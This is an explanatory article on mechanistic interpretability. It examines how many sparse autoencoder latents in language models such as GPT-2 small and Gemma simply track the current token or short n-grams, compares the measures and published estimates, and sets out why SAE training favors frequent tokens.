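# Token identity and input statistics as explanations of sparse autoencoder latents

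## What is a sparse autoencoder latent, and why might it only track the input?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each vector of numbers inside the larger network as a sum of a few vectors from a long list. Each vector on the list has a hidden unit, called a latent, whose value sets how much of that vector goes into the sum. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by the steps they compute, often read latents as the concepts a model works with. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one latent for Arabic script and another for strings of DNA letters in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

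Many latents are simpler, active only on one word or one short run of words. Such a latent could be a step in the model's computation, or it could merely reflect which word was in the text at that point. Researchers find similar latents when they train SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, so this pattern of activity alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

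### Tokens and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with an identifying number. The space before a word usually belongs to the token, so " file" with a space, "file" without one and " File" with a capital are three different tokens with unrelated numbers. The model then uses each number to look up a vector in a table. This vector, called the token's embedding, is the same every time the token occurs.

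The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how these layers communicate. Each layer reads from the vector at a position, computes something, and adds the result back to the same vector. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving aside the vector that some models add to mark the position, the stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$ is

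$$x_t^{(\ell)} = e(w_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} r_t^{(i)}$$

where $e(w_t)$ is the embedding of the token at that position and $r_t^{(i)}$ is whatever layer $i$ added there.

The current token's embedding is therefore present at every position, and before the first layer runs, it is the only information the model has there about the text. Layers only add to the residual stream, so information in it persists unless a layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads do this, so the embedding may fade with depth.

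The model also uses the embedding directly. In a transformer with no layers, the output depends only on the current token, so the model can at best learn which token tends to follow which. Larger transformers keep this direct path from embedding to output. According to Elhage and colleagues, it often encodes token pairs that general grammar rules don't predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### How a sparse autoencoder decomposes the stream

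The numbers in a residual stream vector rarely correspond, one by one, to anything a person could name. One explanation is superposition: a model may represent more features than the stream has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and relying on only a few of them being present at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE with $m$ latents takes a vector $x$ with $n$ entries and computes

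$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} z + b^{\text{dec}} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

The first line is the encoder. It takes the dot product of $x$ with one row of weights for each latent, adds a bias, and applies a function $f$ that sets most of the results to zero. In the earliest SAEs, $f$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's activation $z_j$ by that latent's decoder vector $d_j$ and sums the products to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder vectors form the dictionary.

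The ratio $m/n$ is the expansion factor. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on a layer of 512 neurons, with sizes from 512 latents (a factor of 1) to 131,072 (a factor of 256).

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \right]$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant $\lambda$, and it favors using few active latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) also fixes the length of the dictionary vectors. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening the vectors to match, without reducing the number of active latents.

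TopK SAEs don't need this penalty because their encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so one token can have more active latents than another.

Two numbers usually summarize the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and set L0 between 80 and 320, which is less than half a percent of the dictionary. Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction:

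$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always answering with the average vector.

A made-up example shows how a dictionary can come to include a latent for a single token. Suppose the embedding of " file" has length 5, the latent's encoder row is a unit vector in the same direction, and its bias is −2. Wherever the token is " file", the embedding contributes 5 to the dot product with the encoder row. Suppose the layers' additions shift this by at most 1 up or down, so the activation lies between 2 and 4. At all other positions the dot product is below 2, and the ReLU sets the latent to zero. If the decoder vector also points along the embedding, the latent reconstructs a good part of the embedding at every occurrence of " file", using only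 one active latent.

This example does not depend on what the model does with the word, because the loss contains only $x$, its reconstruction and the latents' activations, and nothing from later layers. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage. Since a latent's effects on the model's output play no part in training the SAE, researchers can use them as independent evidence about the latent.

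Explained variance, which measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations, does not show how many true features the SAE has found. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time and some far more frequent than others. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and the correct L0. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and TopK, the best, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. These percentages may not carry over to language models, because the directions in the experiment were random and independent of one another, and those in a language model probably are not.

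### How a latent gets an explanation and a score

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to interpret by hand, so researchers use another language model to do it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for single neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) developed a cheaper version for SAE latents, which works in three steps.

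They first run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they show a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and a note of how strongly the latent fired. The language model writes a short explanation, which for the invented latent would be something like "the word 'file'". Finally, a language model is given the explanation and other excerpts, and predicts from the explanation alone where the latent fires. The automated interpretability score measures how well it predicts this.

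The explanation of a latent depends on which excerpts are chosen. The simplest approach is to collect the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations from these texts are concise and specific but miss many of the weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths give explanations that cover more cases but are sometimes too vague.

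There are several ways to do the scoring, and three of them are common:

- In detection, the scorer sees whole excerpts and says which ones contain an activation of the latent. For the " file" latent it only has to look for the word.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt carry marks, and the scorer says whether the marks are in the right place. A mark around " file" is right, and a mark around " the" in the same sentence is wrong.
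- In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation value for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. This is the method of Bills and colleagues. By Paulo and colleagues' estimate it costs at least five times as much as the other two.

Fuzzing agrees best with human judgment. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate explanations for 81 latents, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

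An explanation of a latent can be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every activation but also many places where the latent doesn't fire. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is correct but leaves out "stop" after "won't".

Overly broad explanations often score well. Suppose that the " file" latent fired only in legal text, as in "file a complaint", but its explanation was still "the word 'file'". The fuzzing score would barely drop, because " file" is the correct token to mark in any excerpt where the latent fires. The detection score would drop only if the non-activating excerpts included some about computer files, which a random sample of text seldom does. If the word were more common, the sample would more often include uses where the latent doesn't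 fire. In line with this, Paulo and colleagues note that explanations that name the token and ignore the context can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, especially for common tokens.

Researchers often report fuzzing and detection scores as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The scorer gives each example a probability of being a true case, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. If three true cases get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two false ones get 0.5 and 0.1, the true case has the higher probability in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 1.0 means that every true case ranks above every false one, and 0.5 means that the explanation helps no more than random guessing.

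Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every embedding, so that " file" had a different vector each time it appeared. With no stable link between tokens and vectors, fuzzing scores dropped to near 0.5, the level expected by chance.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

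Suppose the " file" latent reaches an AUROC of 0.98. Three claims about it now seem to belong together:

- (a) The latent fires on a particular token or n-gram, that is, a run of n consecutive tokens.
- (b) The latent reflects regularities of the text and not anything the model learned in training.
- (c) The model does not use the latent.

Researchers can establish what triggers a latent from texts and activations alone. To find out whether training had anything to do with it, they need a null model, which is a comparison case without the property in question, such as a transformer with random weights. Whether the model uses the latent is a causal question, which researchers usually test by removing the latent and observing what changes.

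A latent that fires only on " file" may still stay silent on most occurrences of " file". In one of their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in different contexts, such as mathematical text. The current token alone does not explain when such a latent fires, even though a list of its top tokens would show just one word.

Token latents can arise without learning. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their transformer, trained an SAE on the result, and found many latents for single tokens, including "file". But a latent that could have arisen without training may still have come from it, so (b) does not follow from (a). In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for neurons in Meta's OPT models that fire almost always on a group of one to five tokens and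 almost never otherwise. They found 5,351 in the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters. One fires on " title", "title", " titles" and "Title". It adds a vector to the residual stream that makes "holder" more likely as the next token and "title" less likely.

Before training, those four tokens share only their spelling, which the model never sees. Training must therefore have produced the neuron's behavior of grouping them and then promoting "holder". Voita and colleagues studied the model's own neurons, not SAE latents, but an SAE latent that captured this neuron's output would fire on one word and still reflect something the model had learned.

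(c) does not follow from (a) either. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues describe fires on apostrophes. Removing it from the residual stream mainly lowered the logit for "s", which is the score the model gives "s" as the next token. This is expected if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's". Context has some influence on which latent fires, though, since other latents cover the apostrophes in "they'll" and "don't".

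Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran a broader test on latents whose decoder vectors closely match the embedding of one token. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, removing such a latent lowered its token's logit significantly more than removing a comparable latent did. But in some collections of SAEs, the token nearly always stayed close to its original rank, so an effect on the logit does not mean that the model depends heavily on that one latent.

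A latent could matter to the model even if it reflects nothing learned in training except the embedding. If the " file" latent only copies the embedding of " file", it still copies something that the direct path to the output uses to predict the next token. So (b) does not imply (c) either.

A high interpretability score is weak evidence of how a model uses a neuron or latent. In an example from OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a neuron that fires on periods might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. An explanation of when it fires would be the same in both cases. Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether neurons from that study fired on all and only the texts that their explanations described, and whether they played a causal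 role for the concept described. Even for the most confident explanations, error rates were high on the first test and the neurons showed little or no causal effect on the second.

A latent with a complex, context-dependent trigger can also fail the causal test. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Activations are transformed data, so they retain patterns from the data that the model may never use. If two inputs always lie on a curve but the model treats them as independent, an SAE can still find the curve.

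These distinctions matter most to someone who wants to use latents as evidence about what a model is computing. Suppose a latent labeled "dishonesty" actually fires on the token " lie". A monitor that relied on it would raise an alarm at "lie down" and miss every falsehood that doesn't contain that token. It would do no better than a text search, however high the latent's interpretability score. If removing the latent changed what the model wrote next, that would show the model uses the word, but the label would still be wrong.

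## How many latents are explained by the current token or a short n-gram?

Two published estimates of how many latents track a single token differ by a factor of about 300, even though both are for the same SAEs, which Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 small. Each of the model's twelve layers has its own SAE with 24,576 latents. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the latents reconstruct common tokens. Cho and colleagues find 364 single-token latents among all 294,912, or 0.12 percent. Most of the difference comes from what each paper counts as a token latent.

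### Ways to measure token dependence

A researcher can remove the surrounding text and see whether the latent still fires on the token, or leave the text intact and look at which tokens the latent fires on.

Removing text requires extra runs of the model. Let $z_j(w_1, \dots, w_t)$ be the activation of latent $j$ at the last token of a text. Researchers often put a special marker in front of the text to signal its beginning, written $b$ here. The shortest useful input is then the marker and one token $v$, and the latent's response to the lone token is

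$$r_j(v) = z_j(b, v)$$

When inputs differ only in their token, any difference in how strongly a latent fires must come from the token. Dooms and Wilhelm ran every token in the vocabulary through GPT-2 small in this way and counted activations above 5 as strong. They advise using a minimum threshold because weak activations tend to occur where the input vector is not very similar to the latent's encoder row, which suggests that the latent has not detected anything. A latent that responds strongly to only a few tokens is probably helping to reconstruct those tokens.

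The same idea extends to n-grams. Dooms and Wilhelm take the text on which a latent fires most strongly, keep only the last $n$ tokens up to that point, and increase $n$ until the activation returns to at least 90 percent of its peak:

$$n_j^* = \min\{\, n : z_j(b, w_{t-n+1}, \dots, w_t) \geq 0.9 \, z_j(b, w_1, \dots, w_t) \,\}$$

If $n_j^*$ is 1, the current token is enough. If it is 2, the latent depends on a bigram, and if it is 30, the latent depends on text well before the current token. Each latent's value comes from one text, so if a latent fires for several reasons, the value covers only one of them.

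The remaining measures need only a record of where the latent fired. Heap and colleagues use token entropy. They take the excerpts on which a latent fires most strongly and add up its activation separately for each token in the vocabulary. Dividing by the total gives each token's share, and the entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread:

$$p_j(v) = \frac{\sum_{t:\, w_t = v} z_{j,t}}{\sum_t z_{j,t}}, \qquad H_j = -\sum_v p_j(v) \log_2 p_j(v)$$

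The entropy is 0 if the latent fires on only one token and $\log_2 n$ if its activation is spread evenly over $n$ tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applies a simpler related measure, token concentration, to supposed reasoning latents. Token concentration is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on the 30 tokens with the highest mean activation.

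Cho and colleagues start from a list of the 20 tokens that activate a latent most, taken from Neuronpedia, a website with activation data for public SAEs. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the two highest activation values on the list, $k$ the length of the list, and $t_i$ the $i$-th token without its leading space or capital letters. Two numbers describe the latent:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{i : t_i = t\}|}{k}$$

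The gap ratio is high if the top token activates the latent much more strongly than the next one does. Lexical purity is the share of the list made up of forms of the same word. The implementation also groups inflected forms, so "follows" and "followed" count toward "follow". A single-token latent must have a gap ratio of at least 0.3 and a lexical purity of at least 0.6. Its top token must also begin with a space, which is meant to exclude word fragments.

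### Two invented latents

Suppose one latent fires mainly on " file" and weakly on other spellings, and another fires on most words in passages about court cases. The lists below have five tokens instead of 20 to keep the arithmetic short. "Peak" is the latent's highest activation on the token, and "share" is the fraction of the latent's total activation that occurs on that token.

| Token latent | Peak | Share | Context latent | Peak | Share |
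|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " file" | 4.0 | 0.90 | " judge" | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| " File" | 2.4 | 0.05 | " the" | 3.8 | 0.25 |
| "file" | 2.0 | 0.03 | " appeal" | 3.6 | 0.20 |
| "File" | 1.6 | 0.01 | " on" | 3.4 | 0.15 |
| " folder" | 0.8 | 0.01 | "," | 3.2 | 0.15 |

For the token latent, the entropy is

$$0.9 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.9} + 0.05 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.05} + 0.03 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.03} + 2 \times 0.01 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.01} \approx 0.64 \text{ bits}$$

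This is the entropy of a latent that fires evenly on about $2^{0.64} \approx 1.6$ tokens. The gap is $(4.0 - 2.4)/4.0 = 0.40$, and the purity is $4/5 = 0.80$ because four of the five entries are spellings of "file", so the latent qualifies.

For the context latent, the same formulas give an entropy of 2.29 bits (about 4.9 tokens), a gap of $(4.0 - 3.8)/4.0 = 0.05$ and a purity of $1/5 = 0.20$. A real latent of this kind would fire on hundreds of different tokens and have a much higher entropy.

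The gap ratio can exclude a latent because two forms of the same word activate it almost equally, even though high purity requires other forms of the word to be on the list. If " File" activated the first latent in the example at 3.9 instead of 2.4, the latent would be just as closely tied to the word and its purity would stay at 0.80, but its gap would fall to 0.025 and it would no longer qualify.

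Entropy, gap and purity also miss context dependence when a latent fires on the same token each time. Bricken and colleagues' latents for "the" in particular contexts would have an entropy near zero, but removing the earlier text would reveal that they depend on it. The lone-token test can miss firing on other tokens. A latent that responds to " judge" as the only input may also fire on all the other words in a court report.

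### Counts for GPT-2 small

Dooms and Wilhelm also estimate that almost 70 percent of the latents in Bloom's SAEs reconstruct common bigrams. This group overlaps with the latents that reconstruct single tokens, since a latent for " file" will usually fire on "the file" as well, so the two percentages cannot be added together. The paper gives no cutoff for when a latent counts as reconstructing a token or bigram, which makes both figures hard to check.

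At layer 8, 76 percent of the latents respond to at least one lone token. Dooms and Wilhelm used these responses to predict which tokens would activate each latent. Among the latents that responded, the token with the strongest response was a correct match for 39 percent, and at least one token matched for 66 percent. These are about 30 and 50 percent of all latents at layer 8, which is consistent with their overall estimate of 35 to 45 percent. Both shares are well below 76 percent, so many latents respond to some token in isolation but have other triggers in running text.

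The other 24 percent do not respond to any single token. A minority of the layer's latents did not activate on any of the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm found the behavior of these latents more semantically interesting.

Dooms and Wilhelm also read the first 21 latents of the layer-8 SAE by hand. Nine of them fire on a single word or token, such as "told", "Pier" or "recipe" (including its plural). Four fire on a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", and three fire on a set of bigrams, such as the "s" in "20s". Two more combine tokens or bigrams with wider context, and one of these fires on causal phrases like "due to". They attributed two latents to attention, meaning information from earlier text, and could not interpret the last one.

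By this reading, 13 of the 21 latents are tied to single tokens or sets of tokens, and including bigrams raises the count to 16. The sample is small, so the share of latents tied to one word (9 of 21, or 43 percent) has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from roughly 24 to 63 percent.

### A stricter definition in six models

Cho and colleagues apply their three conditions to 3.9 million latents from six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They report that single-token latents make up 1.48 percent of latents in GPT-2 small, 0.47 percent in Gemma-2-2B, 0.14 percent in Gemma-2-9B, and almost none in two models with SAEs from the Llama Scope collection.

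Cho and colleagues calculate these percentages by adding up the single-token latents from every layer and dividing by the number of latents in one layer. For GPT-2 small, they divide 364 by 24,576 and get 1.48 percent. Because the model has twelve layers, the maximum by this method is 1,200 percent. As a share of all the latents in the model, the 364 single-token latents make up 0.12 percent.

The count also depends heavily on the thresholds. The table shows five of the settings tried on GPT-2 small, with both ways of calculating the percentage.

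| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete word required | Latents | Divided by one layer | Divided by all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | no | 12,847 | 52.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

Requiring a complete word has the largest effect. With gap fixed at 0.3 and purity at 0.6, it removes 91 percent of the latents that would otherwise qualify. Many of these may still fire on one token, such as the second half of a long name or a word with no space before it. Dooms and Wilhelm would count them, and the sample they read by hand includes latents for "Ste" and for the letter "L".

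The count also varies with the activation data. Cho and colleagues repeated it on a new export from Neuronpedia, with shorter lists of top tokens, and found 219 latents with five tokens per list and 164 with ten. The figure of 364 comes from the original export with 20 tokens per list, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

Of the 364 latents, 331 (91 percent) are in layer 0, which provides a useful test of the definition. Bloom's SAEs read the residual stream just before each layer, so the layer-0 SAE receives only the token's embedding and a vector for its position. The current token therefore fully explains every latent in this layer, apart from any that track position. A measure of how many latents the current token explains should come out close to 100 percent here, but the three conditions select only 1.35 percent of the layer's latents. They select latents that sharply prefer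 one word and exclude those that respond to a group of words, a word fragment, or several forms of one word about equally.

The other eleven layers have only 33 qualifying latents in total, one of them in layer 8. By Dooms and Wilhelm's test, the strongest lone token correctly matches around 30 percent of the latents in the layer 8 dictionary. Both papers use the same model and SAEs, and this comparison is within a single layer, so the difference must come entirely from the definition and the thresholds.

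### Is the threshold conservative?

Cho and colleagues call their thresholds conservative, based partly on a null distribution for the gap ratio. They model random activation profiles over 20 tokens with a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. The 99th percentile of the gap ratio under this null is 0.77, and they note that their threshold of 0.3 is well below it.

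This comparison supports the opposite conclusion. A conservative threshold would be one that random profiles rarely exceed, so it would have to be near 0.77 or higher. How many random profiles exceed 0.3 depends on the settings of the Dirichlet distribution. If all sets of 20 shares are equally likely, the probability that the gap exceeds a value $g$ is

$$P(\text{gap} > g) = \prod_{i=2}^{20} \frac{i}{i + g/(1-g)}$$

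For $g = 0.3$ this is about 0.35, so roughly a third of random profiles would pass. The 99th percentile in this version of the null is about 0.68. The paper's value of 0.77 implies somewhat more uneven profiles, and a larger share of those would pass.

The whole test may still be strict, because a latent must also meet the conditions on purity and complete words, which the null distribution does not cover. There is better evidence that most of the 364 latents do depend on the current token. Neuronpedia's written explanation contains the top token for 64 percent of them, compared with 8 percent of other latents. Their decoder vectors, which the three conditions do not use, have a mean cosine similarity of 0.67 with the embedding of the top token, compared with 0.39 for other latents. The definition therefore seems to produce fairly few false positives but to miss many latents that depend on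 the current token.

### Why Llama Scope seems to have almost none

The two models with almost no single-token latents are Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Cho and colleagues report that the share of such latents is 46 times lower than in Gemma-2-9B, a similarly sized model whose SAEs come from Google's Gemma Scope collection.

Much of this difference comes from the detection method. Llama Scope trained its SAEs with TopK and then converted them to JumpReLU, which sets activations below a threshold to zero. According to Cho and colleagues, this conversion changes the distribution of activations, which their three conditions rely on.

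For their causal experiments, they use a different method, based only on decoder vectors. They compute the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and every token embedding, then apply the gap formula to the two highest values. A latent qualifies if its gap is in the top 1 percent for its layer and its highest similarity is above 0.2. This method finds 2,872 single-token latents in Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.27 percent of all SAE latents. All of them fire on the expected token at least once in a sample of 4,096 text sequences. In Gemma-2-9B, the counts for the 42 layers add up to 3,759, or 0.55 percent, which is about twice the share found in Llama-3.1-8B with the same method.

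The decoder method is no better as a measure of how common token latents are, because it can never select more than 1 percent of a layer. Cho and colleagues compared eight SAE architectures at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found nearly the same share of single-token latents in six of them, between 0.92 and 0.99 percent. They conclude that the activation function makes little difference there, but all six figures are just below the method's maximum, so they would look alike even if the true shares were far apart.

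Some of the Gemma percentages may mix the two methods. For Gemma-2-2B, the paper reports 0.47 percent overall and 0.50 percent in layer 0, but the overall figure includes layer 0, so it cannot be the lower of the two if both were calculated the same way. The layer 0 figure matches a count made with decoder vectors. The same problem affects a comparison of layers, in which the paper reports that layer 0 contains 91 percent of the single-token latents in GPT-2 small but 3 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The GPT-2 count uses activations, while the Gemma count uses decoder vectors and a limit of 1 percent per layer, which forces the latents to be spread across layers.

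### Dictionary size and depth

Larger dictionaries contain a higher proportion of single-token latents. In GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues find that the share rises from 0.8 percent at an expansion factor of 4 to 1.48 percent at a factor of 32, growing roughly as the dictionary size to the power of 0.3. Because the dictionary is also eight times larger, the number of these latents rises about fifteenfold, from around 25 to 364.

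Dooms and Wilhelm find a similar trend when they apply the lone-token test to SAEs of different sizes that Bloom trained on layer 8. The smallest dictionaries have too few latents for any to be specific to one token or a few. In medium-sized dictionaries, a latent often covers several tokens, and in the largest, many latents respond strongly to only a handful. The share of token latents in a model should therefore be reported with the dictionary size.

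This complicates the apparent decline from GPT-2 small to the Gemma models. The Gemma Scope dictionaries in the study have 16,384 latents per layer, an expansion factor of only about 7 in Gemma-2-2B and less than 5 in Gemma-2-9B. If the power law from GPT-2 held for Gemma, this difference alone would reduce the share from 1.48 percent to about 0.9 percent in the 2B model and 0.8 percent in the 9B model. The reported figures are 0.47 and 0.14 percent, so something else must contribute. Vocabulary size may contribute, since Gemma's tokenizer has about 256,000 tokens, roughly five times as many as GPT-2's, which leaves far fewer latents per token. The three models differ in several ways at once, so the data cannot show whether larger models produce fewer token latents.

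Dooms and Wilhelm report that latents respond mostly to single tokens in early layers and more often to bigrams in later ones. Heap and colleagues find that token entropy rises from layer to layer in trained models from EleutherAI's open Pythia family, but stays lower when the weights are random.

Written descriptions of latents provide similar evidence. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe latents in a small formal language. This language has separate symbols for an exact string ("color"), the forms of a word ("color", "colors", "coloring") and a category of meaning ("red", "blue"), and can restrict any of them to a context, such as politics. They sampled 1,000 latents per layer from Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs and from two sets of Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Single-element descriptions are more common in early layers. In later layers, descriptions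 get longer, word forms become less common and categories of meaning become more common. The descriptions are based on each latent's ten strongest examples, so they may miss what the latent does at lower activations.

### What "many latents" can mean

The evidence indicates that many latents in the middle layers of GPT-2 small track tokens. In a layer 8 dictionary of 24,576 latents, roughly a third to a half have triggers that a single token at least partly predicts, and the small sample read by hand supports this estimate. The 76 percent of latents that respond to some token alone are not necessarily all token latents. Cho and colleagues' figures do not show that token latents are rare, because their conditions exclude nearly all latents even in a layer where only the token and its position can matter.

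For larger models the evidence is less direct. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, remark that many latents in ordinary SAEs detect specific words or syntactic patterns, but they give no count. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, instead counted latents that surface patterns do not explain. They drew 1,000 latents at random from the 65,536 in a BatchTopK SAE trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B. For each latent, a judge saw ten texts on which it fired strongly, without knowing which SAE it came from. The latent passed if one stable concept or function fitted at least six of the texts and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain them.

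Only 172 of the 1,000 latents passed, or 17.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 20 percent. The remaining 82.8 percent include latents with no recognizable pattern as well as latents that follow a surface rule, and the surface rules may involve formatting or longer phrases, so this group can't all be counted as token latents. Still, the result suggests that latents for high-level concepts are a minority in this dictionary, in a model about 70 times larger than GPT-2 small.

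All these figures count each latent once, however often it fires. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the latent for "triangle" is active on about 0.009 percent of tokens, or one in 11,000, but it counts as much as a latent that fires several times on every page. The share of token latents in a dictionary can therefore be very different from their share among the latents active on a typical token. Someone reading the active latents for a particular text would need the latter share.

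## Why does training a sparse autoencoder produce token latents?

How often a pattern occurs also matters during training, because an SAE's loss is an average over all the tokens in the training text. A latent that slightly reduces the error on a very common token can lower this average more than one that greatly reduces the error on a rare pattern. The current token strongly affects the residual stream, so a single latent can remove much of the error. Dooms and Wilhelm attribute token latents to these two properties of the data. A separate argument about the sparsity penalty leads to a similar conclusion.

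### Why common patterns get latents first

Suppose a pattern occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and a latent for it lowers the loss by $\Delta_i$ at each occurrence. The average loss then falls by

$$G_i = p_i \, \Delta_i$$

A token that makes up 1 percent of the text occurs 1,000 times as often as a context pattern that appears once in 100,000 tokens, such as a particular kind of legal argument. If $\Delta_i$ is 10 for both, the token's latent lowers the average loss by 0.1 and the context latent lowers it by 0.0001. To lower the loss as much as the token's latent, the context latent would have to remove 1,000 times as much error per occurrence. Squared error grows with the square of a vector's length, so the pattern's contribution to the activation would have to be about 32 times as long as the token's.

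A dictionary has many latents, so the context pattern only has to be more useful than the least useful latent that would otherwise be included. But many single tokens are more common than the pattern, which occurs about once in 100,000 tokens. The latent for "triangle" in GPT-2 small is active nine times as often, on about one token in 11,000. Under Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, about 8,800 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would occur more often than the pattern. Common bigrams are also candidates for latents.

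Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a formal version of this argument. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular parts of the activation space. The expected loss is then a sum over features:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i \, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

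Here $N$ is the size of the dictionary, $n_i$ is the number of latents for feature $i$, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains when the feature occurs. In the simplest case, a feature is either absent or present with strength 1. A feature with no latent adds a loss of 1 each time it occurs. One latent reconstructs the feature perfectly and leaves only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, so it reduces the average loss by $p_i(1 - \lambda)$. The best solution therefore gives one latent to each of the $N$ most frequent features, and a larger dictionary adds features in decreasing order of frequency.

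Some features vary in more than one dimension, like the points on a circle. Additional latents can keep lowering the error by covering ever smaller parts of the circle. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most frequent feature behaved like this and the error fell slowly with each new latent. An SAE with 100 million latents covered just 3 million features, because most of the latents went to the most frequent one.

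This may apply to very common tokens, whose activations vary with context. In the example above, a second latent for the 1 percent token would reduce total error as much as the context latent if it removed only a thousandth as much error per occurrence. That could explain why Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents for "the". But Michaud and colleagues do not apply their model to tokens and leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on artificial features that also varied in strength, extra latents soon stopped helping.

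Real latents may also represent several features each. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, many of which tended to occur together. They argue that when a dictionary is too small, mixing several features in one latent lowers the loss. Stronger correlations between features improved the reconstruction but made the latents slightly worse at detecting individual features. Ranking features by frequency therefore predicts only approximately what a dictionary will contain.

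### Common tokens have lower reconstruction error

Dooms and Wilhelm found that many n-grams in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary n-gram. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams, so a bigram that makes up one in 1,000 token pairs is 2.5 million times as common as it would be if all bigrams were equally likely.

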